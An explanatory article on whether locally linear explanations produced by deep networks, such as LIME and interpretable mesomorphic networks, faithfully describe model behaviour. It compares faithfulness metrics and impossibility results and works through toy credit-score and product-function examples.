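# Faithfulness of locally linear explanations in deep networks, and whether local fidelity regularisation improves it

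## What is a locally linear explanation, and which networks produce one?

A locally linear explanation is a short formula, with an intercept and one coefficient per input feature, that is meant to describe how a machine-learning model behaves near a particular input. A lender might want one for a refused loan, or a doctor for a patient's risk score. Some deep networks output these coefficients for each input and compute the prediction from them. The coefficients can give a correct prediction without describing how the network behaves near the input, so researchers have proposed adding a training term, local fidelity regularisation, to make the coefficients match that behaviour.

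### Coefficients and contributions

A locally linear explanation takes its form from linear regression, where the output is f(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₚxₚ and the w's are fixed numbers. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, give three reasons why people can interpret such a model. The features are measured quantities, each parameter gives the size and direction of its feature's effect, and the terms add up, so each feature's effect stays separate.

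The coefficient wⱼ is the change in the output when feature j rises by one unit and all other features stay constant (scikit-learn documentation, *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*). The contribution wⱼxⱼ is the part of this particular output that the formula assigns to feature j.

Suppose a network gives a credit applicant 595 points, with an intercept of 500 and the coefficients below. The numbers are invented.

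| Feature | Value | Coefficient | Contribution | Average applicant | Contribution relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousand pounds a year) | 40 | 2 | +80 | 35 | +10 |
| Debt (per cent of income) | 30 | −1.5 | −45 | 40 | +15 |
| Credit history (years) | 6 | 10 | +60 | 8 | −20 |

The sum is 500 + 80 − 45 + 60 = 595. Read as a regression, the formula adds 10 points for each extra year of credit history and subtracts 1.5 for each extra percentage point of debt. If the lender recorded income in pounds, the income coefficient would shrink to 0.002, but income's contribution would stay at 80. Molnar makes the same point in *Visual Interpretation* with a person's height in metres and centimetres.

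A feature's contribution also depends on the reference value it is measured from. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, multiply each coefficient by the difference between the feature's value and its training average, as in the last column. The baseline is then 590, the score that this applicant's formula would give an average applicant, and debt adds 15 points instead of removing 45, because 30 per cent is below average. Both columns are correct arithmetic on the same coefficients, but they use different reference values, and a user who sees only "debt: +15" needs to know which was used.

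A feature's coefficient and its contribution can also have opposite signs. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) describes an applicant with an 8 per cent loan rate, coding each condition as +1 if the applicant meets it and −1 if not. The coefficient on "at least ten years of credit history" is −0.11. The applicant has less than ten years, so the condition contributes +11 percentage points, which a low debt ratio partly offsets with −3.

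### Deep networks, gradients and penalties

An ordinary linear regression uses the same coefficients for everyone, so it fits poorly if an extra year of credit history matters a great deal for a new borrower and hardly at all for someone with thirty years of it. A deep network can represent such patterns. It has many layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through a simple non-linear function. The weights in those sums are the network's parameters. Usually no single parameter belongs to income or to debt, so their effects can't be read directly from the parameters as they can in a regression.

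A loss function measures the gap between the network's predictions and the known answers, for instance by squared error. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss, which it finds by computing a gradient, a list of partial derivatives. Each partial derivative is the rate at which a quantity changes when one of its arguments changes and the others stay fixed.

Explanations use the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs, written ∇f(x). It gives the rate at which the output would change with income, debt and credit history, starting from this applicant. In a linear regression, ∇f(x) is the list of coefficients and is the same for every applicant, but in a deep network it generally differs from one applicant to the next.

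A regularisation penalty is a term added to the loss to discourage something other than prediction error. Training then minimises prediction loss + λ × penalty, where λ sets the penalty's weight. The L1 penalty, for example, is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. It pushes small coefficients to zero, which shortens the explanation.

### Fitting a linear model after training

One way to get a linear explanation leaves the trained network alone and fits a linear model to its outputs around the input of interest. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to work on any model that a user can query. For an input x, LIME looks for

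ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

Here f is the network, G is a family of simple models, and Ω(g) measures how complicated the candidate g is. The term L is a weighted squared error, the sum over sampled points z of πₓ(z)(f(z) − g(z′))², where z′ is a simplified version of z. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) falls as the distance D from x grows. In practice the procedure runs as follows:

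1. Describe the input by on/off switches, such as whether a word is present in a text or whether a patch of an image is visible or greyed out.
2. Make many altered copies by turning random subsets of the switches off.
3. Convert each copy back into a form the network accepts and record the network's output.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
5. Select K switches with the lasso (a regression with an L1 penalty), then fit their coefficients by least squares.

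The result depends on σ, the width of the neighbourhood, which has no obviously right value. A wide neighbourhood averages over regions where the network may behave quite differently, while a narrow one leaves few samples with any weight. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the network is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest estimating how well the explanation fits the sampled points and showing that estimate to the user.

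LIME's objective doesn't require its formula to reproduce the network's output at x. Koriche and colleagues found that LIME systematically missed this output on classification and regression tasks. Their own method imposes w·x = f(x) as a constraint. LIME sometimes had a smaller average error than their method on the surrounding points, which they attribute to LIME not having to match the output at x.

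Correlated features cause a further problem because several linear formulas can then fit the same local outputs equally well, and at most one of them corresponds to how the model reached its prediction. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) emphasise this problem in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, and call explanations fitted after training "rationalisations". That label seems too strong to apply to every use, since a good local fit helps to predict what the network will do nearby. But the fitted formula plays no part in producing the prediction, which motivates the alternative.

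### Networks that generate their own coefficients

The alternative is to build the explanation into the model. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in keeping the two apart: interpretable models are readable by design, whereas explanation methods come afterwards to a model that nobody can read. For linear explanations, the built-in version has the form

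f(x) = w₀(x) + Σⱼ wⱼ(x)xⱼ.

A locally linear explanation looks like a regression, except that a deep network computes new coefficients for each input. Statisticians have long used varying-coefficient models, which Fan and Zhang (2008), in *Statistical methods with varying coefficient models*, trace to work by Cleveland, Grosse and Shyu in 1991. In those models, the coefficients typically depend on a separate variable, such as time or a country's stage of development. In the networks, the coefficients are computed from the same features they multiply.

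Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola built the self-explaining neural network (SENN) by generalising linear regression in stages. They first let the coefficients depend on the input, giving f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx. For images, they next replaced the raw features with a small number of concepts h(x), because single pixels mean little to people, giving f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x). A SENN has a concept encoder that computes h(x), a second network that computes the coefficients θ(x), and an aggregation function that combines the products, in the simplest case by summing them. Setting h(x) = x recovers the version with raw features.

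If no expert supplies the concepts, the SENN learns them. Its encoder is trained as part of an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input from a compressed version, and a sparsity constraint discourages overlap between concepts. People then interpret each concept by looking at the training examples that activate it most. On handwritten digits, one concept seemed to correspond to diagonal strokes like those in sevens. A separate penalty ties θ(x) to the gradient of the output.

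Lobet and Chiaromonte object that learned concepts add a second black box, because a reader has to trust both the coefficients and someone's interpretation of the concepts they multiply. This objection is serious for images but much weaker for tabular data, where each column already has a meaning. The interpretable mesomorphic network (IMN) works with tabular data.

Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, use a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the parameters of another model, to generate a linear model in the original features. They call the combined network "mesomorphic", a chemist's word for an intermediate phase, because it is both deep and linear. The hypernetwork, which is the uninterpretable backbone, takes in a row x of the table and returns the coefficients w₀(x), …, wₚ(x). The linear layer multiplies these by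 the same row and sums the results. Training minimises the prediction loss plus an L1 penalty on the generated coefficients. An explanation takes one pass through the network, whereas LIME has to query the model many times and fit a new regression for every input.

For classification, the backbone generates a separate set of coefficients for each class c. The linear formula gives each class a logit, an unbounded score z_c, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities: p_c = exp(z_c)/Σₖ exp(zₖ). Logits of 1.2 for "repays" and 0.2 for "defaults" give probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, interpret the coefficients by their effect on the logits, where the formula is linear, and treat each class as its own regression. Looking at one class alone can mislead,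 because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A feature that adds 2 to every class's logit has no effect on the probabilities, even if that contribution looks large.

Kadra and colleagues use the contribution wⱼxⱼ to measure importance because setting feature j to zero, which stands for removing it, changes the linear formula's output by wⱼxⱼ. They standardise numerical features, so zero means the average and the contributions resemble the last column of the credit table. But this calculation keeps the coefficients fixed when the feature changes, whereas an IMN would generate new ones.

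Other designs reach a similar formula by different means. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) group many of them under one equation with input-dependent coefficients and distinguish them by the constraint each places on those coefficients. In B-cos networks, for example, the constraint is built into the layers, and the whole network reduces to a single linear map for each input. Like LIME, the TICL³ method of Eisenberg and colleagues fits a new linear function for each query, using training rows that a large pretrained model represents as similar to it. Unlike LIME, it adds this function as a correction to a shared linear model and uses the result to make the prediction. Eisenberg and colleagues note that the feature contributions do not include each feature's effect on the choice of rows or on the fitted coefficients.

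### The right output from doubtful coefficients

For the applicant with 595 points and six years of credit history, the coefficients imply that a seventh year should raise the score to 605. But if the lender enters seven years, the backbone computes a new intercept and three new coefficients, and the model's form doesn't guarantee that the new total will be 605. The original total of 595 doesn't show whether the coefficients predict this change correctly, because an intercept of 595 and three zero coefficients would have given the same total.

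Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wrote that, without further constraints, a model of this form is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep network, so they added their gradient penalty. Kadra and colleagues held instead that the hypernetwork learns by itself to generate similar linear models for neighbouring points. They checked this on a toy problem with two interlocking half-moons, using the line generated for each point to classify that point's neighbours. The line was right 84 per cent of the time with 10 neighbours from each class, and 77 per cent with 200. That is some evidence of local validity, but the test only checks which side of the line a neighbour falls on, so multiplying the intercept and every coefficient by ten would not change the result.

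Hammer and colleagues share these concerns and propose local fidelity regularisation to address them in IMNs. The dispute is over whether the coefficients that produce a network's output also describe how that output changes when the input changes and, where they don't, whether a penalty during training can make them do so.

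## When does a linear explanation count as faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaves on the input in question. Researchers agree on this definition, but their tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace the disagreement to a gap in the definition, since nobody can check an explanation for accuracy without first deciding how to interpret it. A user might read a list of coefficients as a prediction of how the output will change, as a ranking of the features, or just as a shortlist of the features that matter, and the same list can be accurate under one of these readings but not another.

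### Four explanations of one function

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ is small enough to work through by hand. At the point (1, 2) it equals 2, and so do these four linear formulas:

- the tangent, −2 + 2x₁ + x₂
- the x₁-only formula, 2x₁
- the x₂-only formula, x₂
- the constant, 2

A linear explanation is exact at a point x if w₀ + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ = f(x), and all four formulas meet this condition. A formula fitted after training, such as LIME's, can fail it by giving a different output from the model's. An IMN meets it by construction, so checking the condition can't reveal a fault in an IMN's explanations.

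The formulas no longer agree once the input changes. At (1.1, 2.1) the function equals 2.31, while the tangent gives 2.30, the x₁-only formula 2.20, the x₂-only formula 2.10 and the constant 2.00.

Gradient agreement compares the coefficients with the model's partial derivatives, for instance by the squared distance Σⱼ(wⱼ − ∂f/∂xⱼ)². The gradient of x₁x₂ is (x₂, x₁), which at (1, 2) equals (2, 1), the tangent's coefficients. This measure detects an error in the sign or size of any coefficient. But a gradient describes only an infinitesimal step. Adding 0.01 sin(100x₁) to the function changes its output by at most 0.01 but its slope by as much as 1, so coefficients that matched the new gradient could predict the output at x₁ = 1.1 poorly.

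Neighbourhood fidelity uses steps of a real size. It takes K nearby inputs x̃₁, …, x̃_K and averages the squared error of the linear formula on them:

(1/K) Σₖ (f(x̃ₖ) − w₀ − Σⱼ wⱼx̃ₖⱼ)².

For the product function, a neighbour (1 + d₁, 2 + d₂) has the output 2 + 2d₁ + d₂ + d₁d₂. A formula that is exact at the point therefore misses by (2 − w₁)d₁ + (1 − w₂)d₂ + d₁d₂. If d₁ and d₂ are independent normal draws with mean zero and standard deviation s, the expected squared error is

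s²[(2 − w₁)² + (1 − w₂)²] + s⁴.

The bracketed term is the squared distance from the gradient. The s⁴ term comes from the function's curvature, and no choice of coefficients can remove it. The table uses s = 0.1.

| Explanation | Prediction at (1.1, 2.1), true value 2.31 | Squared distance from gradient | Neighbourhood error | Scaled infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent (−2; 2, 1) | 2.30 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
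| x₁-only (0; 2, 0) | 2.20 | 1 | 0.0101 | 1.01 |
| x₂-only (0; 0, 1) | 2.10 | 4 | 0.0401 | 4.01 |
| Constant (2; 0, 0) | 2.00 | 5 | 0.0501 | 5.01 |

The last column rests on a measure from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. They define the infidelity of an explanation Φ as

E[(IᵀΦ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²],

where I is a random perturbation of the input. IᵀΦ is the change in output that the coefficients predict, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the change that occurs. Since infidelity compares changes, it ignores the intercept: the formula (0; 2, 1) gives 4 at the point, which is wrong, and still has the same infidelity as the tangent. For a formula that is exact at the point, infidelity and neighbourhood error are the same quantity.

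Raw infidelity grows with the size of the perturbations, so Hammer and colleagues divide it by the variance of the perturbations to get scaled infidelity. They describe this as effectively the mean squared error of the local gradients. In the example, scaled infidelity equals that error plus s². The extra term is negligible at s = 0.1, but at s = 1 it gives even the tangent a score of 1.

Scaling the error by the perturbations does not correct for the scale of the output. If a model's output hardly changes, near-zero coefficients have a low error, and switching the output from pounds to pence multiplies every explanation's squared error by 10,000. The coefficient of determination, R² = 1 − (squared error)/(variance of the output), corrects for this. In the example, R² is 0.998 for the tangent, 0.80 for x₁-only, 0.20 for x₂-only and 0 for the constant.

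### Stability

Two applicants with nearly identical files would be surprised to get very different coefficients. Yeh and colleagues measure this by the largest change in the explanation within a radius r of the input:

max over ‖y − x‖ ≤ r of ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖.

Measuring stability requires a rule that gives an explanation at every input, not just at (1, 2). The tangent's rule is w(x) = (x₂, x₁), so when the input moves a distance r, the coefficients also move exactly r. The constant's rule puts the whole output x₁x₂ into the intercept and keeps both coefficients at zero, which makes it perfectly stable even though it is the worst explanation in the table. Yeh and colleagues point out that any explanation that never changes trivially gets the best stability score. They use stability together with infidelity, and find that moderate averaging of explanations over a small area can improve both.

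For a network that computes its output from its own coefficients, stability has a closer link to fidelity. The error that the formula at x makes on a neighbour y is

f(y) − w₀(x) − w(x)·y = [w₀(y) − w₀(x)] + [w(y) − w(x)]·y.

If the intercept and the coefficients both barely change between an input and its neighbour, the formula must predict the neighbour well. A stability score that leaves out the intercept loses this guarantee, because the intercept may change a lot even when the coefficients don't.

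### Removing features and ranking them

Many standard scores come from removing a feature, which again means setting it to a reference value such as zero or the average.

Faithfulness correlation, which Shanklin and colleagues attribute to Bhatt and colleagues, uses random, equal-sized sets S of features. It correlates the drop in output when S is removed, f(x) − f(x without S), with the sum of the attributions in S. An attribution is any number an explanation assigns to a feature, whether a coefficient or a contribution. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) presents XAI-Bench, a benchmark whose version of the metric removes one feature at a time. It correlates each feature's weight with |E[f(x′)] − f(x)|, where x′ is x with that feature redrawn from its distribution given the others.

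Correlation stays the same if every attribution becomes ten times larger, so these scores can't detect coefficients of the wrong size, which is why Hammer and colleagues prefer scaled infidelity. Small choices in the definition also affect the result. The correlation formula as printed drops the sign of the change in the model's output but keeps the sign of the explanation's weight. Suppose the lender from the credit example used its formula for every applicant and the features were unrelated, so that the model is a plain regression. Replacing income, debt and credit history by their averages then changes the credit score by 10, 15 and 20 points in absolute terms. The contributions relative to average, +10, +15 and −20, are exactly right, but their correlation with these changes is −0.79. The coefficients (2, −1.5 and 10) have a correlation of 0.68, and only the absolute contributions reach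 1.

Monotonicity adds features one at a time, from the most heavily weighted to the least, and counts how often a feature changes the output by more than the next one does. (This follows Liu and colleagues' verbal description; their formula reverses the inequality.) It depends only on the order of the weights. It can fail when features interact. For the function x₁x₂, with zero as the reference, adding the first feature changes nothing and adding the second changes the output by 2, whichever feature comes first, so both rankings get the same score.

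In any removal test, the network may not have been trained on inputs with features removed, so its output on them may mean little. ROAR (remove and retrain) addresses this by deleting the top-ranked features from every training example, retraining the network and measuring how far performance falls. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021), which describes a software library, lists two scores based on ROAR, ROAR-faithfulness and ROAR-monotonicity, which use the retrained model to estimate each feature's effect. But retraining produces a different network. If two features are nearly identical and one is deleted, the new network can use the other, so the deleted feature looks unimportant even if the original network relied on it.

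Shapley correlation compares the weights with Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which features could be added:

vᵢ = Σ over S without i of [|S|!(D − |S| − 1)!/D!] × (F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S)).

D is the number of features, and F(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known. For x₁x₂ at (1, 2), with zero as the reference, each feature adds 0 if it comes first and 2 if it comes last, so each has a Shapley value of 1. Because the two values are equal, their correlation with anything is undefined. Dividing each Shapley value by its feature's value gives the coefficients of a fifth explanation, (0; 1, 0.5), which is also exact at (1, 2). It predicts 2.15 at (1.1, 2.1), which is less accurate than the x₁-only formula's prediction.

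That fifth explanation does better under a different test. If the perturbation sets x₁, x₂ or both to zero with equal probability, the function always drops by 2, but the tangent predicts a drop of 4 when both are set to zero. The tangent's infidelity is then 1.33, the same as for the x₁-only and x₂-only formulas, while the Shapley coefficients score 0.67. Yeh and colleagues prove a more general result: the gradient minimises infidelity for tiny changes to one feature at a time, and Shapley values minimise it for suitably weighted feature removals.

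Faithfulness scores can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four on/off features and an output of 20. Removing only the first, second, third or fourth feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively, so the attributions (12, 3, 2, 1) have zero infidelity for single removals. These attributions rank the first two features highest, and removing both lowers the output by 14. The attributions (2, 1, 4, 3) rank the last two highest, and removing both lowers it by 19, so a test that rewards large drops scores the second list higher.

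Liu and colleagues found that faithfulness metrics disagree on real explanation methods too. They scored six methods and a set of random weights on a network trained on non-linear data with correlated features. The method breakDown had the best monotonicity (0.562) and the worst Shapley correlation (−0.127). Random weights scored 0.525 on monotonicity, above LIME's 0.517, so a difference in that score seems to carry little information. L2X had the second-best infidelity although its Shapley correlation was about zero. Its weights sum to one, so they were probably too small to produce large errors.

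Neighbourhood fidelity or infidelity over modest steps looks like the right test for coefficients that a user will read as rates of change. Other uses need different tests. For example, US lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that picks the factors with the largest Shapley contributions relative to an approved applicant. Those factors account for the gap between the two applicants, but they may be a poor guide to the effect of an extra thousand pounds of income.

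### The model and the data

All of these measures concern the model, so a faithful explanation of a bad model accurately describes bad behaviour. Some tests instead use synthetic data whose labels come from a known formula, and compare the explanation's coefficients with that formula. Hammer and colleagues generate labels from h = 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus noise, so the true local effects of x₁ and x₂ are 1 + x₂ and 1 + x₁. At their test point, (−0.0951, −0.3330), these are 0.667 and 0.905, and the true intercept is 0.968.

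Unlike the correlations, this test can detect coefficients of the wrong size. It measures faithfulness to the network only if the network has learned h, including its slopes. A low prediction error doesn't guarantee this because, as the sine example shows, a tiny ripple in the output can change the gradient a lot.

The problem gets worse when features are correlated. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, describe a case where the labels depend on features A and B, and features C and D are correlated with them. A network could use C and D and still be very accurate. An explanation that correctly showed the network using C and D would fail a comparison with the true formula for the labels.

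They direct this criticism at XAI-Bench, among others. To make an XAI-Bench dataset, Liu and colleagues draw features from a known distribution, such as a multivariate normal with correlation ρ between every pair. They pass each feature through its own function, add up the results to get the labels, and rescale the labels to mean 0 and variance 1. The functions may be smooth curves, steps, or straight lines with weights such as 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Someone then trains a model on the data. Because the feature distribution is known, the averages F(S) in the Shapley formula can be calculated without estimating it. For example, with ρ = 0.5, learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected value of x₁ from 0 to 0.5.

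The benchmark's "ground truth" Shapley values come from the trained model's outputs, so the criticism applies less to them than to a direct comparison with the labelling formula. It still applies in part, because averages that respect correlations give some credit to a feature the model ignores if that feature is correlated with one the model uses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and also offer averages that treat the removed features as independent of the rest. Agarwal and colleagues instead generate well-separated clusters with independent features, each cluster with its own set of relevant features, and prove that any accurate model of such data must follow the true explanation.

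The step functions in XAI-Bench show a problem with equating faithfulness with matching the gradient. A step function is flat except at its jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, but its Shapley values are not. A linear explanation with zero coefficients would correctly describe the function in a small enough neighbourhood, yet completely fail the Shapley test.

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) distinguishes how well a linear model fits a network from how well one fits the data in regression problems. For each dataset, he trains a network, a linear regression on the true answers, and a linear "surrogate" on the network's outputs. The linearity score λ is the R² between the surrogate and the network. He checks the score on y = x sin(x) with noise, for x between −4 and 4. The network reaches an R² of 0.98 and both linear models about −0.01. The score is also −0.01, which is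 correct because no straight line fits this function.

On medical insurance costs, the surrogate reproduces the network well (λ = 0.92), but its R² on the true costs is only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for ordinary regression. A linear formula can therefore match a network closely and still predict the real outcome worse than a regression fitted directly to that outcome.

The size of that drop looks a little suspicious. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits to the data used for scoring, the figures would imply that a linear correction could raise the network's R² from 0.87 to about 0.98, which seems unlikely for real insurance bills. Part of the drop may come from the fitting procedure. The distinction doesn't depend on the size of the drop, though, and a second dataset also supports it. Eshbaugh trained on the middle 80 per cent of the California housing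 data by income. λ was about 0.65 in both that group and the top tenth, but the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle group and 0.086 lower in the top tenth. The surrogate matched the network about equally well in both groups, but the network no longer predicted house prices well in the top tenth.

These surrogates use one formula for a whole dataset, so the numbers don't apply to explanations of single inputs, though the reasoning still does. A training penalty that makes coefficients agree with the network can at best make them as accurate as the network.

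### Choosing the neighbourhood

Every test based on nearby inputs depends on how "nearby" is defined. In the product example, if only x₁ varies, the x₁-only formula has no error. If x₁ and x₂ always rise by the same amount, any two coefficients that add to 3 fit equally well, so (−1; 3, 0) is as good as the tangent. Adding independent noise to each feature would expose the difference, but with real data it produces unrealistic inputs, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of credit history. Correlation also makes feature rankings unreliable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear.

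The width of the neighbourhood is also a choice. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, found that making it very small can backfire with LIME, even though any smooth function looks straight from close enough. They used LIME to explain a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on data about wines. With LIME's default width for tabular data, σ = 0.75, the coefficients looked normal. At σ = 0.1 every coefficient was zero, and increasing σ from 0.75 to 100 reordered the features.

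The zeros arise because LIME doesn't adapt its altered copies of the input to σ. When σ is small, nearly all the weight falls on the original input, and a regression can't estimate a slope from what is effectively one point. S-LIME instead draws the copies from a distribution whose width is σ and weights them equally. As σ shrinks, S-LIME's coefficients approach the model's gradient, provided it exists.

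S-LIME wouldn't have helped with the wine example at very small widths, because a random forest is piecewise constant and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gaudel and colleagues say that S-LIME then returns zeros that are mathematically correct but useless, and they advise using a larger σ for such models. S-LIME also needs inputs that can vary continuously, which rules out text.

Could one explanation at least be good for every neighbourhood? Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that it can't, unless the model is itself simple. They show that eight popular methods, including LIME and plain gradients, all fit a linear function to the model and differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss. They then define the distance between a model f and a family G of simple functions as

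d(f, G) = min over g in G of (max over x of the loss of g at x),

the worst error that even the best simple function must make somewhere. Their theorem is that for any explanation that is accurate on one neighbourhood, another neighbourhood exists where its largest error is at least d(f, G).

The proof uses the fact that every function in G has an error of at least d(f, G) at some input, so one can choose a neighbourhood that contains that input. In the product example, on the square that extends one unit either side of (1, 2) along each axis, the tangent is off by 0.01 at (1.1, 2.1) and by 1 at the corner (2, 3), where the function equals 6 and the tangent gives 5. No linear formula keeps its error below 1 at all four corners.

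The theorem assumes only that the loss is zero exactly when the explanation matches the model, and that the critic may pick the second neighbourhood freely. This freedom limits the theorem's practical use, because the neighbourhood where the explanation fails may be far from any input of interest. The proof also doesn't imply that an explanation accurate at one width fails at twice that width. If the model is linear, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem is vacuous. A best explanation does exist for a fixed neighbourhood and loss.

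Han and colleagues also tested explanation methods on a network with three hidden layers that predicts life expectancy. They perturbed the features that each method ranked lowest, and a smaller change in the output counted as a better result. When they set features to zero, LIME and other methods built on zeroing or scaling the input did best. When they added random noise, plain and smoothed gradients did best. Which method did best depended largely on the test perturbation, so a network trained to be linear over one kind of neighbourhood should do better in tests that use the same kind.

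### When attributions must add up

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that requiring attributions to add up to the output can make them useless for questions about local behaviour. The requirement is attractive because it leaves none of the output unexplained. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method's attributions sum to f(x) − E[f(X)], the gap between this output and the average output over a baseline distribution. A linear method, in their sense, gives each feature the attribution it would get alone whenever f is a sum of one-feature functions. SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

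The theorem also needs the baseline to reach outside the neighbourhood of interest, and the family of possible models to be rich enough to include certain piecewise linear functions. Ordinary neural networks usually qualify. A user then looks at a feature's attribution and tries to decide between two local behaviours, say whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any decision rule,

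specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where these are the rule's guaranteed rates of correct answers under each of the two behaviours. Ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin does equally well.

An attribution can satisfy completeness without reflecting how the model behaves near the input, as an example with one feature shows. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness forces the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0). One model rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. Another rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.75 and then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both receive an attribution of 1, although near the input the first model's output is rising and the second's is falling. With more features, linearity lets the same construction work on each feature separately.

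This is a worst case over models, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

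The theorem doesn't directly cover an IMN, because completeness requires a fixed baseline average. An IMN's contributions sum to f(x) − w₀(x), where the intercept w₀(x) changes with the input. An IMN still shares the weakness behind the theorem, as the example of the applicant with 595 points showed.

For small enough changes to a feature, the gradient correctly detects whether a model is sensitive to it, and all the attribution methods work on linear models. A user can also query the model directly instead of using attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to detect more than 90 per cent of cases where any of ten features matters, with no false alarms, provided the model's output can't change faster than a known rate.

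That last condition is an assumption about the model, and some such assumption seems unavoidable. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly concludes that common methods for fitting explanations after training give a user no information about an arbitrary function, but become informative once the user knows that the function is simple or robust enough. Penalising local linear error is an attempt to train networks for which such an assumption holds.

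## Why can a network predict well with misleading coefficients?

Training an IMN on its predictions alone constrains its coefficients very little, because the prediction loss depends only on the total they produce, and many different sets of coefficients produce the same total. The L1 penalty in the IMN's loss narrows the choice, but it is often lower for a wrong explanation than for the right one.

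### One equation, many explanations

A linear explanation of an input with p features has p + 1 unknowns, the intercept and the coefficients. The output supplies one equation:

w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₚxₚ = f(x).

The solutions form a p-dimensional family, because one can choose any p coefficients and then set the intercept to give the required total. The credit applicant with 595 points has an income of 40, debt of 30 and a credit history of 6. An intercept of 500 with coefficients 2, −1.5 and 10 gives 595, and so does an intercept of 410 with coefficients 2, +1.5 and 10. The second formula adds points for debt, so an applicant who believed it would try to borrow more.

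Ordinary regression avoids this problem because everyone shares the same coefficients. A thousand applicants supply a thousand equations in four unknowns. In an IMN, a thousand applicants also supply a thousand equations, but each applicant brings four new unknowns. Collecting more data doesn't change this. For any prediction function F and any coefficient functions wⱼ(x), the intercept

w₀(x) = F(x) − Σⱼ wⱼ(x)xⱼ

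reproduces F exactly on every possible input. Perfect predictions are therefore compatible with any coefficients at all. In practice a single backbone computes all the coefficients, and a network of limited size tends to give similar coefficients to similar inputs. That is a real restriction, but a loose one.

*HyConEx* (Marszalek, Movsum-zada and colleagues, 2025) uses this freedom. Its classifier generates linear coefficients in the same way as an IMN, but they also serve as directions for changing the decision. Subtracting Wₘ, the coefficients for another class m, from the input x should give a counterfactual, meaning a realistic input close to x that the network assigns to class m. Extra loss terms train the network to meet these three conditions. The coefficients for the other classes are therefore distances to move along each feature rather than rates of change, yet the classifier's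 accuracy remained competitive with standard methods.

One remedy is to fit each explanation's coefficients to several similar training rows, as TICL³ does, so that they have more equations to satisfy. A formula that put the whole prediction on one feature would usually predict the other rows badly. The extra rows only help with features that vary among them. If all the similar applicants have the same debt, their scores give no information about the effect of debt. Eisenberg and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the method's linear scores, but they note that the bound doesn't show that the fitted slopes improve the correction.

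### The terms missing from the coefficients

Differentiating the IMN's formula with the product rule gives

∂f/∂xⱼ = wⱼ(x) + ∂w₀/∂xⱼ + Σₖ xₖ ∂wₖ/∂xⱼ.

A reader who treats wⱼ as the rate of change uses only the first term. The other terms, which describe how the intercept and the coefficients change with xⱼ, don't appear in the explanation of a single input.

Suppose that for each extra year of credit history the backbone lowers the applicant's income coefficient by 0.3 and changes nothing else. The credit history coefficient is 10, but the derivative is 10 + 40 × (−0.3) = −2. With seven years of history the score is 500 + 1.7 × 40 − 45 + 70 = 593, which is two points lower than before, although the credit history coefficient implies a ten-point rise. The feature values multiply the changes in the coefficients, so a small change in the coefficient of a large-valued feature can outweigh wⱼ.

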